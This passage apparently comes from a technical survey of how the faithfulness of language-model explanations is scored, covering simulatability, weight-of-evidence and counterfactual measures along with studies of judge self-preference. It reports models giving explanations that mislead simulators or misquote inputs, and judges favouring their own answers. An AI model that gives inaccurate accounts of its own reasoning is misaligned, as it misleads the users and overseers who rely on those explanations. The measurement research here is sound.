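$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^{*}|} \sum_{x' \in C^{*}} \mathbf{1}[h_e(x') = M(x')].$$

A model might answer that eagles can fly and give the explanation "all birds can fly". This implies that the model would also answer "yes" for sparrows, swans, penguins and ostriches. If it answers "yes" for sparrows and swans but "no" for penguins and ostriches, the explanation's precision is 0.5. The narrower explanation "eagles can fly" covers only questions such as "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?". If the model answers "yes" to both, the narrower explanation's precision is 1.

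Precision therefore favours narrow explanations, and Chen and colleagues pair it with generality, which measures how varied the covered questions are:

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^{*}|(|C^{*}|-1)} \sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x''),$$

where $\alpha$ is the similarity between two questions. One of their three similarity measures divides the number of words the questions share by the number of different words in the two together, ignoring common words like "can". Any two of the four bird questions share one word out of three ("fly"), so "all birds can fly" has a generality of 2/3. The two eagle questions share two words out of four, which gives 1/2. Across their experiments, generality and precision were almost uncorrelated, so a selector would have to decide how much each should count.

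The simulator has to follow the explanation even when it is false. If a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks, the simulator should predict that the model will answer "yes" for pigs. A simulator that relied on its own knowledge would predict "no", and the explanation would not be penalized for being false. People acting as simulators are allowed to fill gaps with common knowledge, such as the fact that pigs are omnivores. Even with these rules, people often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.504 for yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, and 0.265 for guessing which of two replies a model would prefer. GPT-4's answers matched people's about as well as people's matched each other, with agreement of 0.486 and 0.296.

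On the yes-or-no questions, precision was 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. Random guessing would give 50%, but Chen and colleagues did not test a simulator that saw no explanation, so these figures don't show how much the explanations contributed. To check the measure, they also made the models justify the wrong answer to questions the models had originally answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. The measure can therefore detect an explanation that argues for the wrong answer, but telling A1 from B1 is harder because both argue for the right one.

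Writing the questions from each explanation also makes candidate explanations harder to compare, because each is tested on different questions. A1 would get questions about experience and B1 questions about gaps. "Other applicants were stronger" might allow no predictions at all, which would leave its precision undefined. A fair ranking needs the same set of questions for every explanation.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

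Mayne and colleagues fix the questions independently of the explanations and include the missing baseline. Their Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

The denominator is the simulator's error rate without the explanations. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. When the baseline is high, a small change in accuracy has a large effect on the score. For example, going from 0.95 to 0.96 gives an NSG of 0.20.

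The questions come mostly from real records, such as patients who may have heart disease and employees who may leave their jobs. Each record is paired with others from the same dataset that differ from it in at most two features. Using real records avoids the strange sentences that random insertions produce, and changing two features at once can reveal how they interact. A separate set of moral dilemmas provides pairs that differ in which groups of people are at risk.

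They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models served as simulators, and four of them were also among the 18. Explanations helped for every model. The average NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.7%. Plain accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

The NSG differed widely between tasks. Across the models, it was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, so a simulator would have done much better without its explanations. Some errors were also unavoidable because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer could have reached an NSG of only 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%.

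### The model's own explanation or another model's

Better predictions do not by themselves show that a model reported its own reasons, because any sensible account of heart disease might help a simulator guess how a model diagnoses it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, then having the simulator predict the original model's answers again.

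| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than those from other models in every model family. Mayne and colleagues reasonably conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply, perhaps because models that give the same answer often rely on similar features.

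One of their examples shows how the test can separate two explanations of the same prediction. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's listed her low salary, junior position, age and education. In the second record, her education and time at the company had both increased, and the two models gave different predictions. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's. If both explanations had been candidates for GPT-5.2's prediction, the one about her time at the company would have scored higher.

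Without explanations, simulators predicted too many changes. When the explained model kept its answer, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues regard this as a correction of the simulator's errors, which it is, but part of the gain may arise merely because a confident explanation makes the original answer seem more settled.

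Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators were wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. The definition does not require the simulators to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may only have failed to correct a mistake.

### When the same explanations stop helping

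The measured gain also depends on how much the simulator already knows. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a simulator from 65.0% to 76.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%. These figures give an NSG of 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. The five simulators broadly agreed, however, on which models had the most useful explanations. In a different setting, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary explanations helped none of five simulators, and that explanations from specially trained models misled the strong simulators.

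People may gain less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean the model would also answer that police officers are in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

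Results also varied by question type. On follow-up questions that included extra facts, people's accuracy rose from 76% to 82%. On questions that GPT-3.5 had written freely, it fell from 56% to 54%. With 100 predictions per type, differences this small could be chance. When the question included extra facts, the stronger of two language-model judges was already 62.7% accurate without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge, so it had little room to improve. On the questions that people also answered, a language-model judge made the same predictions as the participants only about 60% of the time. A model's score may therefore be a poor measure of what people would learn, although GPT-4 matched human judgements well in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

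*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions about short passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Some explanations came from the models themselves. Others came from an attribution method that removes or changes parts of the passage to see which matter most. Hong and Roth put the top-ranked part into a fixed sentence template or had GPT-4o-mini turn it into more fluent text. The gains below are in the share of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

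| Explanation | Gain across the three models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most important sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most important word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent version did far worse than the template that quoted a whole sentence, probably because GPT-4o-mini lost some useful detail when it condensed the evidence into one short sentence. If the two versions had exactly the same content, the score would depend heavily on wording. A large difference between B1 and B2 in the hiring case would need the same check, because either the two texts are not strict paraphrases or the simulator's predictions depend on their wording.

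The large gain for chain of thought contrasts with the experiments described earlier, in which it did about as well as post-hoc explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that the shorter explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful than the models' reasoning. The choice of questions may explain the difference, since a chain of thought can nearly give away the answer to some follow-up questions. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought for the first question had already noted that the passage didn't mention this office, so the simulator correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

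Much of the information in the chains was not specific to the model, either. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and of predictions about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points. As in the experiment with swapped explanations, the 5.8-point difference is better evidence about Llama's own reasons than the 24.0-point gain alone.

### MaNtLE: choosing the rule that agrees best

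The studies above score explanations to compare models or methods. MaNtLE, by Menon and colleagues, uses such a score to choose which explanation to show the user. It explains classifiers that work on tables of data, such as a program that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. MaNtLE is a T5 model, separate from the classifier, trained on about 200,000 artificial tasks with known rules. It takes around ten examples with the classifier's predictions and generates a rule to account for them, such as "If fruit color is red, then apple".

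Because the rules have a regular form, a program can translate them into instructions and apply them. For $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with predictions $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the faithfulness score of a rule $e$ is its rate of agreement with the classifier:

$$F(e) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[e(x_i) = y_i].$$

Here $e(x_i)$ is the label the rule gives to input $x_i$. A rule that matches the classifier on seven examples out of ten scores 0.7.

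Menon and colleagues compared three ways of producing the final rule. Greedy decoding produces a single rule. The beam version produces 20 rules by beam search and returns the one with the highest agreement. The per-feature version generates a rule starting with "If" and the feature's name for each feature, and also returns the rule with the highest agreement. If there are five features, such as age or education, the candidates will include rules about all five.

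In one experiment, another classifier followed the rules to label new examples. The results seem to show that selecting from the beam doesn't work.

| Task | Greedy | Best of 20 from beam search | Best per-feature rule | Human-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting forged banknotes | 50.6% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| Diagnosing liver disease | 44.6% | 40.5% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
| Judging tic-tac-toe endings | 63.0% | 56.8% | 57.8% | 66.1% |

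Selecting from the beam beat greedy decoding on one task and lost on two. But these percentages measure how often the second classifier predicted the true label, so they show how useful the rules were for the tasks and provide little evidence about faithfulness. A rule could describe a classifier perfectly and still score badly if that classifier made many mistakes.

The relevant experiment measured agreement with classifiers. Menon and colleagues trained four kinds on each of three datasets, which covered income, travel insurance and reoffending. For each of the 12 combinations they drew 100 sets of ten examples and generated rules for each set. They measured agreement both on those ten examples and on unseen ones. Averaging their results over the 12 combinations gives:

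| Method | Agreement on the ten examples | Agreement on unseen examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Best of 20 from beam search | 69.5% | 55.1% |
| Best per-feature rule | 72.2% | 55.4% |

Selecting a rule from the beam raised agreement by about 14 points on the examples used to choose it, but by less than two points on unseen examples. The first figure is inflated because the same ten examples were used to choose the rule and to score it. If 20 independent rules each guessed at random between two labels, the best of them would match about 79% of ten examples on average. Rules from one beam are much more alike, so luck still inflates the best score, but by less.

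The small gain on unseen examples was quite consistent. Selecting from the beam beat greedy decoding in 11 of the 12 combinations and tied in the other. The per-feature version beat greedy decoding in only seven, and nearly all of its average advantage came from the income data, where agreement rose from 49.3% to 56.1%. These modest results are direct evidence that choosing from a pool can give a more faithful explanation than greedy decoding.

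More examples make the selection more reliable. In a further test on the income data, Menon and colleagues generated rules from eight sets of ten examples and kept the rule that agreed best with the model across all the sets. This improved the per-feature version on both measures, but not the beam version. They attribute the difference to the variety of the rules, which is consistent with the repetition they had seen in the beam version's rules.

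They also compared MaNtLE with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's outputs near an input, and Anchors, which searches for rules that predict the classifier with high precision. With at most 15 calls to the classifier, the per-feature version's agreement was, in relative terms, 37% higher than LIME's and 11% higher than Anchors'. LIME normally uses thousands of calls, so this limit put it at a considerable disadvantage. In a separate study, 23 people predicted an income classifier's answers before and after seeing explanations. MaNtLE's explanations improved their predictions in 46% of cases and worsened them in 19%. LIME's explanations, produced without the limit on calls, improved them in 15% of cases and worsened them in 38%.

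MaNtLE explains a group of predictions rather than a single one. Given ten applications, it might return "If the gap is over 12 months, then reject", which could match nine of the decisions but be wrong about the applicant whose decision we want to explain. A system can get closer to explaining her decision by giving MaNtLE ten altered versions of her application instead of applications from ten people.

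### Ranking the explanations of one prediction

To rank candidates this way, a system fixes $K$ altered inputs $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$ in advance and runs the explained model on each. It then gives the simulator $S$ the original input, the prediction and one candidate explanation, and asks it to predict the result for every altered input. The score is

$$F(x, y, e, M) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[S(x, y, e, x'_k) = M(x'_k)\big].$$

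The simulator's accuracy without an explanation is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it, or converting the result into an NSG, can't change the ranking. That accuracy is still worth measuring because it shows whether the best candidate is better than no explanation.

The table below applies the score to the job applicant example. The first two results come from the edits described earlier, and the last two are similar ones invented for illustration. Explanation C, which cites both her experience and the gap, appears twice because readers could interpret it two ways.

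| Altered application | Model | Prediction from A1 | Prediction from B1 | From C, if either reason is enough | From C, if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, two years' experience | accept | reject | accept | reject | accept |
| 18-month gap, six years | reject | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| No gap, six years | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| No gap, one year | accept | reject | accept | reject | accept |
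| **Correct predictions** | | **1 of 4** | **4 of 4** | **2 of 4** | **3 of 4** |

B1 scores highest under either reading. If a simulator with no explanation gets two right, the NSG is 1 for B1 and −0.5 for A1, so A1 would leave the applicant worse informed than no explanation would. C's score depends on the simulator, because the text doesn't state how the two reasons combine. Using several simulators would reveal such ambiguities, and a large disagreement between them might be a reason to choose a clearer candidate.

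This method needs more computation than checking mentions. With 20 candidates and ten altered inputs, the explained model still runs ten times, but the simulator runs 200 times, plus ten more for the baseline. Generating separate questions for each candidate, as Chen and colleagues do, would require 200 runs of the explained model instead of ten. The simulator can answer several questions in one call, but its earlier answers might then influence later ones.

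A score based on ten inputs is also coarse, since one prediction changes it by 0.1, and MaNtLE's results show how easily an explanation can win a small test by luck. Testing the winner on altered inputs that weren't used to select it would give a fairer estimate of its accuracy.

Some recent training methods already score explanations in a similar way. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* scores sampled chains of thought, and *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) scores a group of candidate explanations against the same sample of the model's behaviour. In one *Self-CTRL* experiment, the model imitates the flips of a biased coin and its explanation gives the probability of heads, so a formula can replace the simulator. If the model produces seven heads in ten flips, an explanation that gives 0.7 has a log-likelihood of −6.1, and one that gives 0.5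 has a log-likelihood of −6.9. Free-text reasons for a rejection seldom allow such an exact calculation.

The altered inputs have to be close enough to the original for the explanation to apply. Mayne and colleagues found that the NSG fell as they allowed the altered inputs to differ from the original in more features. An application for another job, from somebody with a different degree, might test the simulator's general knowledge more than it tests B1. But if the altered inputs are too close to the original, or differ only in features that never affect the decision, every candidate explanation may get the same score.

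Even a perfect score shows only that an explanation predicts the model on the inputs tested. Suppose the test applicants with a long gap are the same ones who are currently out of work. "She is currently unemployed" would then predict the decisions as well as B1. Features often coincide like this in real records, which is a drawback of taking altered inputs from them. To tell the two explanations apart, the system needs an application from somebody who had an 18-month gap but now has a job.

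## Scoring explanations by their support for the answer

Testing whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour on other inputs requires running the model on those inputs. Other scores use the original input and measure how strongly the explanation supports the prediction. The idea is that an explanation that would fit an acceptance as well as a rejection cannot show why the model rejected an applicant.

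### Weight of evidence

The usual measure of support is the weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, applied it to classifiers. It works with odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. With $O(h)$ for the odds of hypothesis $h$ and $e$ for the evidence,

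$$\mathrm{woe}(h : e) = \log \frac{O(h \mid e)}{O(h)} = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \lnot h)}.$$

The first form of the weight of evidence measures how much the evidence changes the odds of the hypothesis, and the second measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the two are equal. In one example, learning that a patient has a fever roughly doubles the odds of flu, so the fever's weight is log 2, or about 0.69. This weight doesn't depend on how common flu is. The same weight would raise a 10% chance of flu to about 18%, and a 1% chance to about 2%.

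Weights can also be added. The log odds after seeing a piece of evidence equal the log odds before it plus its weight. The weight of several pieces together is the sum of their weights, as long as each weight is calculated given the earlier pieces.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues treated parts of the input as the evidence, so their explanations are lists of weights for features such as a fever. Zhao and Daumé treat a whole free-text explanation as the evidence. This change matters because the model writes a post-hoc explanation after receiving the answer, whereas a patient's fever doesn't depend on what the doctor concludes.

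### PEX consistency

Zhao and Daumé call their score Prediction-EXplanation (PEX) consistency. With $M(e \mid x, y)$ for the probability that model $M$ writes explanation $e$ when the prompt states the input $x$ and answer $y$, and $\lnot y$ for the opposite answer, it is

$$C(e) = \log \frac{M(e \mid x, y)}{M(e \mid x, \lnot y)}.$$

This is the ratio that SCOTT used to choose tokens, applied to a finished text. The probability of a long text is hard to estimate well and depends on its length, so Zhao and Daumé used Bayes' rule to turn the score around:

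$$C'(e) = \log \frac{M(y \mid x, e)}{M(\lnot y \mid x, e)} - \log \frac{M(y \mid x)}{M(\lnot y \mid x)}.$$

They computed this adjusted version in all their experiments. For the first term, they gave the model the review, asked whether it was truthful or deceptive, added the explanation under the label "Analysis", and recorded the probabilities of the two answers. The second term uses the same question without the explanation. $C'$ measures how much adding the explanation changes the model's odds on its own answer. Both prompts include the review, which matters because an explanation alone is often not enough to recover the answer. As with the PiCSAR sum, $C$ and $C'$ may not match exactly in practice, because the prompts differ.

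### A well-supported wrong reason

In the hiring case, the generator writes A1 with probability 0.20 and B1 with probability 0.15 when the prompt states that the model rejected the applicant. Suppose both probabilities would be 0.01 if the prompt stated that the model had accepted her. The table adds a third, empty explanation with invented probabilities.

| Explanation | Probability given "reject" | Probability given "accept" | $C(e)$ |
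|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (experience) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| B1 (gap) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| "She was unsuitable for the job." | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 5.3 |

A1 scores higher than B1, even if further tests have shown that experience did not affect the decision. Both explanations are equally improbable after an acceptance, so dividing by that probability ranks them in the same order as maximum-likelihood decoding. The empty explanation scores higher than both because nobody would write it about an applicant who got the job. This is the label leakage that Hase and colleagues tried to correct for.

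Adding reasons can also raise an explanation's score. If the two reasons in C count as independent pieces of evidence, their weights add up to 5.7, and C scores higher than any other explanation in the table. A true but irrelevant remark about her experience would therefore raise the score of an explanation that was already complete.

For these reasons, consistency is at most a necessary condition for faithfulness. Zhao and Daumé present it as necessary, since a faithful explanation cannot support both a prediction and its opposite. On that view, a system could use PEX to discard candidates that support the wrong answer, but it would need another score to choose among the rest.

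### What a negative score means

Zhao and Daumé measured the consistency of explanations from three open models: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 13B and Yi 1.5 9B. They first fine-tuned the models on labelled hotel and product reviews, because the original versions were barely better than guessing at spotting fake reviews. They counted explanations that scored below 0 as inconsistent and those above 2 as consistent. A score of 2 means the explanation multiplies the odds of the answer by about 7.4.

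By this standard, 85.6% of Mistral's explanations, 75.4% of Llama's and 61.7% of Yi's were inconsistent. The abstract summarises this as "more than 62%". Zhao and Daumé conclude that the inconsistent explanations must also be unfaithful.

That conclusion is too strong. The models had learned to answer directly after a review, so any text between the review and the answer might lower their confidence. Suppose a model gives "truthful" a probability of 99.9% from the review alone and 80% when an explanation is added. $C'$ is then −5.5, although the model still strongly favours the same answer. Mistral's average score on hotel reviews was similar, at −5.6. Scoring a neutral text of the same length would show how much of such a drop is due to the explanation's content.

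An accurate explanation may also repeat something the model has already taken into account. The application shows an 18-month gap, and if that gap has already had its full effect on the decision, B1 adds no new evidence and could score about zero even if it is accurate.

The original ratio $C$ has a different weakness, because it depends on what the model writes to defend an answer it never gave. In a case like GPT-4's two explanations of the hotel review, a model could actually treat positive language as a sign of honesty, report this correctly, and then misuse the same fact when prompted to defend the opposite answer. The first explanation would still be true even though the second was bad.

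The score also depends on the prompt's wording. Zhao and Daumé scored the same explanations with three versions of the prompt and compared the rankings by Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and 0 when they disagree on half. The 90% intervals ran from 0.21–0.33 for the least similar rankings to 0.52–0.60 for the most similar. A correlation of 0.27, the middle of the lowest interval, means that two prompts order more than a third of pairs differently, although Zhao and Daumé call the score relatively robust. Most of the pairs compare explanations of different reviews, so agreement could be higher or lower among candidates explaining one prediction. When scores are as close as 3.0 and 2.7, a system should try several prompts before choosing.

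### Training on the ranking

Zhao and Daumé used the ranking to build training data. For each review and prediction, they sampled 40 explanations at a temperature of 1.0 and another 40 at 1.2, and ranked all 80 by $C'$. For hotel reviews, they paired explanations from the top 10% with explanations from the bottom 10%, and required the higher score to be above zero and the lower score below it. For product reviews, they used the top and bottom 5% and dropped that requirement, because many explanations of "deceptive" predictions had low scores. Each review supplied up to eight pairs.

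They trained the models on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more probable relative to the other. DPO did not change the fine-tuned classifier, which still made the predictions and computed the scores.

A separate experiment tested whether the new explanations were more faithful. A "student" model learned from 10 or 20 reviews, each with the classifier's prediction and an explanation. It then predicted the classifier's answers on new reviews without seeing any explanations, so it could not copy the answers from them. The table shows average consistency before and after DPO, and the students' F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

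| Reviews and model | Consistency before | Consistency after | Student F1, predictions only | Student F1, with old explanations | Student F1, with DPO explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Mistral | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Hotels, Llama 2 | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Hotels, Yi 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Products, Mistral | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
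| Products, Llama 2 | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Products, Yi 1.5 | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

Zhao and Daumé report that consistency improved by between 43.1% and 292.3%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score can be negative. The 43.1% is Mistral's rise from −6.5 to −3.7 on product reviews, so the average explanation was still well below the threshold for inconsistency. The 292.3% is Yi's rise from 1.3 to 5.1 on hotel reviews. After training, three of the six averages were still negative and only two were above 2.

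The pool of sampled explanations limited what training could achieve. For Mistral, the highest score in the pool averaged −2.1 on hotel reviews and −2.8 on product reviews, so users shown the top-scoring explanation of 80 would often have seen one that failed the test.

The students' results are better evidence because they were not used in the pairs or the training. F1 rose in all six cases, by 1.5 to 9.7 points, and every rise was statistically significant. But the size of the F1 gain did not match the size of the gain in consistency. The largest F1 gain, Yi's 9.7 points on product reviews, came with the smallest gain in consistency.

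The experiment also can't fully distinguish explanations that describe the classifier faithfully from explanations that teach students the task well. The classifiers closely matched the true labels (F1 scores of 93% or 94% on the validation data), so a student who learned to spot fake reviews would predict the classifier well even if the explanations misdescribed how it worked. Training students on explanations from a different model that gave the same answers, like the swap Mayne and colleagues made, would test for this. Zhao and Daumé also note that their check evaluates a whole system rather than single explanations.

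An explanation can score higher for supporting the answer and still misdescribe the input. In one example, Mistral classified a complaint about a cramped hotel room as truthful, and its explanation relied partly on the reviewer's recommendation of another hotel. That explanation scored −2.7, probably because mentions of rival hotels appear more often in explanations of why a review is deceptive. The DPO version scored 2.0 and cited specific details and the reviewer's annoyance, but it misquoted the review, replacing the word "view" with "gift".

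### FaithLM: contradicting the explanation

PEX adds an explanation to the prompt and measures how much the answer gains. *FaithLM* (2024) adds the opposite of the explanation and measures how much the answer loses. With $f(x)$ for the model's output, here the score or probability of its original answer, and $\lnot e$ for a statement that contradicts the explanation, the score is

$$S(e) = f(x) - f(x \mid \lnot e).$$

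In one example, a model answers "No" when asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The explanation is that similar poles push each other away. Another language model reverses this to say that similar poles pull each other closer. When the reversed statement is added to the prompt, the first model changes its answer to "Yes", so the original explanation counts as faithful.

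The method also tries to improve explanations. An explainer model writes one, and the system scores it. The explainer then receives all earlier explanations with their scores and writes a new one intended to score higher. This repeats until the contrary explanation changes the model's answer or a fixed number of rounds has passed (20 in the main experiments). A similar loop improves the prompt that asks for explanations.

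In the experiments, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 explained the answers of two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, to questions about everyday knowledge, causes and effects, and written passages. After 20 rounds, the explanations scored clearly higher than those from two simpler methods. But the loop works to raise this score, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a gain on a separate measure would be. The revised explanations were also more similar to human-written ones, though this similarity is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

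A deeper difficulty is that a language model may just follow its prompt. If the prompt states that similar poles attract, "Yes" is the obvious answer to the magnet question, even for a model that originally answered "No" by recalling a similar question. The changed answer therefore shows that the contrary statement can influence the model, but not that the original principle did.

This could mislead a selector in the hiring case. The contrary of A1 might be "Two years' experience is plenty for this job", which the model could treat as an instruction about the company's standards. The contrary of B1 would be "There is no gap in her employment", which the application contradicts. If the model relies on the application, its decision will not change, and A1 will score higher even though the gap caused the rejection. "She was unsuitable for the job" would again score very high, since its contrary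 is almost an instruction to accept her.

The contrary text also has to contradict the original explanation. Two language models trained for natural language inference checked 100 explanations from each of two datasets, and classified at most 86% of the contrary explanations in one dataset and 82% in the other as contradicting the originals. C raises a further problem, because denying either of its reasons makes the sentence false. A system that denied both together could not show which of them mattered.

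Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, tried two scores that belong partly to this family. One uses small edits to an explanation that make it support another answer, and counts the original as faithful if the model switches to that answer. The other averages three tests, including one in which the model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer. The two scores led to different labels for about half of the explanations, partly because Dhaini and colleagues always labelled the top quarter on the averaged score faithful and the rest unfaithful.

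The highest-scoring explanations were then used in prompts as worked examples. Compared with a random choice, this raised average accuracy by only 0.010 with one score and 0.009 with the other. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing by the edit-based score raised the accuracy of Llama 70B by 0.371 and lowered that of Mistral 7B by 0.405. These results show that the choice of score can greatly affect accuracy, but they are only indirect evidence about faithfulness, because the experiment measured how useful the explanations were as examples, and many of them justified a correct answer that the model had not given.

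### FACT-E: comparing a chain with damaged versions

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) selects one chain of thought from $K$ candidates for the same question. To select it, the method gives each chain two scores, one for how well its steps follow from one another and one for how well they support the answer.

To score the steps, they cut the chain after one of its steps and keep the beginning. The language model then writes a new continuation that contains a deliberate error, such as a wrong operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction. Finally, the model compares the original continuation with the damaged one. For a chain $r$ with $L$ steps and $m$ kinds of error, the step score is the share of comparisons that the original wins:

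$$D(r) = \frac{1}{m(L-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{original after step } i \succ \text{version with error } j\big].$$

For the answer score, the model judges $N$ times whether the chain is enough to reach the correct answer. If $J_n$ is 1 for a "yes" on trial $n$ and 0 for a "no",

$$A(r) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} P(J_n = 1 \mid x, r)\, \mathbf{1}[J_n = 1].$$

The total score is the product of the step score and the answer score, $R(r) = D(r)\,A(r)$. Suppose a chain has five steps and there are five kinds of error, which gives 20 comparisons. If the original chain wins 18 of them, the step score is 0.9. If the model's judgment is "yes" with probability 0.9 in two of three trials and "no" in the third, the answer score is 0.6 and the total is 0.54. Because the scores are multiplied, a convincing conclusion cannot make up for broken steps, or vice versa.

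Checking every cut is expensive, so a lightweight version checks only a few, chosen at random. Sun and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-14B and GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500, and on CommonsenseQA. Averaging their results over the four models gives these accuracies:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
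| Ordinary chain of thought | 89.8% | 77.4% | 77.9% |
| Majority vote among samples | 90.8% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| FACT-E, lightweight | 91.4% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| FACT-E, standard | 89.9% | 82.1% | 81.7% |

The better version of FACT-E beat the majority vote by 0.7 points on GSM8K, 2.1 on MATH-500 and 2.2 on CommonsenseQA. Some individual gains were larger. For example, DeepSeek-V3 reached 89.0% accuracy on CommonsenseQA with FACT-E, against 85.0% with the majority vote. But each test used 500 questions, so a difference of a point or two for one model could easily be chance. The lightweight version also beat the standard one on two of the three benchmarks, which is odd if checking more steps improves the selection.

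Including five of the selected chains in the prompt as worked examples also raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 49.6% to 63.4%.

These results are about correct answers. Sun and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the steps are correct and logically connected, but such steps may not reflect what drove the model's answer. For example, they score two chains of reasoning about the length of side $DE$ in a right-angled triangle, where the sine of angle $D$ is 0.7 and the side opposite is 7. One chain correctly gives the hypotenuse as 10 and $DE$ as $\sqrt{51}$, and scores 0.998. The other wrongly uses $DE$ as the hypotenuse, gives its length as 10 and scores 0.

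That is an excellent result for somebody who wants the right answer. But if the model had answered 10 and a user wanted to know why, the second chain might be a perfect explanation, since its mistake leads straight to that answer. FACT-E would reject the chain because it is wrong. The answer score has this effect on explanations of any incorrect prediction, provided the judge spots the error.

In another example, two chains correctly conclude that 1 raised to a very large power is 1. One includes the mathematically irrelevant remark that any number to the power of 0 is 1, and scores only 0.596. The score cannot show whether the remark influenced the model's answer.

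### When a model judges its own text

FACT-E relies on the model to judge text it wrote, and models tend to favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 positions.

The size and cause of this self-preference are harder to establish because a model may rate its own text higher when that text really is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate bias from real differences in quality, and found that much of the preference shown by stronger models was justified. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge favours its own wrong answer, appeared particularly on questions the judge handled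 badly. It decreased when the judge wrote out long reasoning before its verdict.

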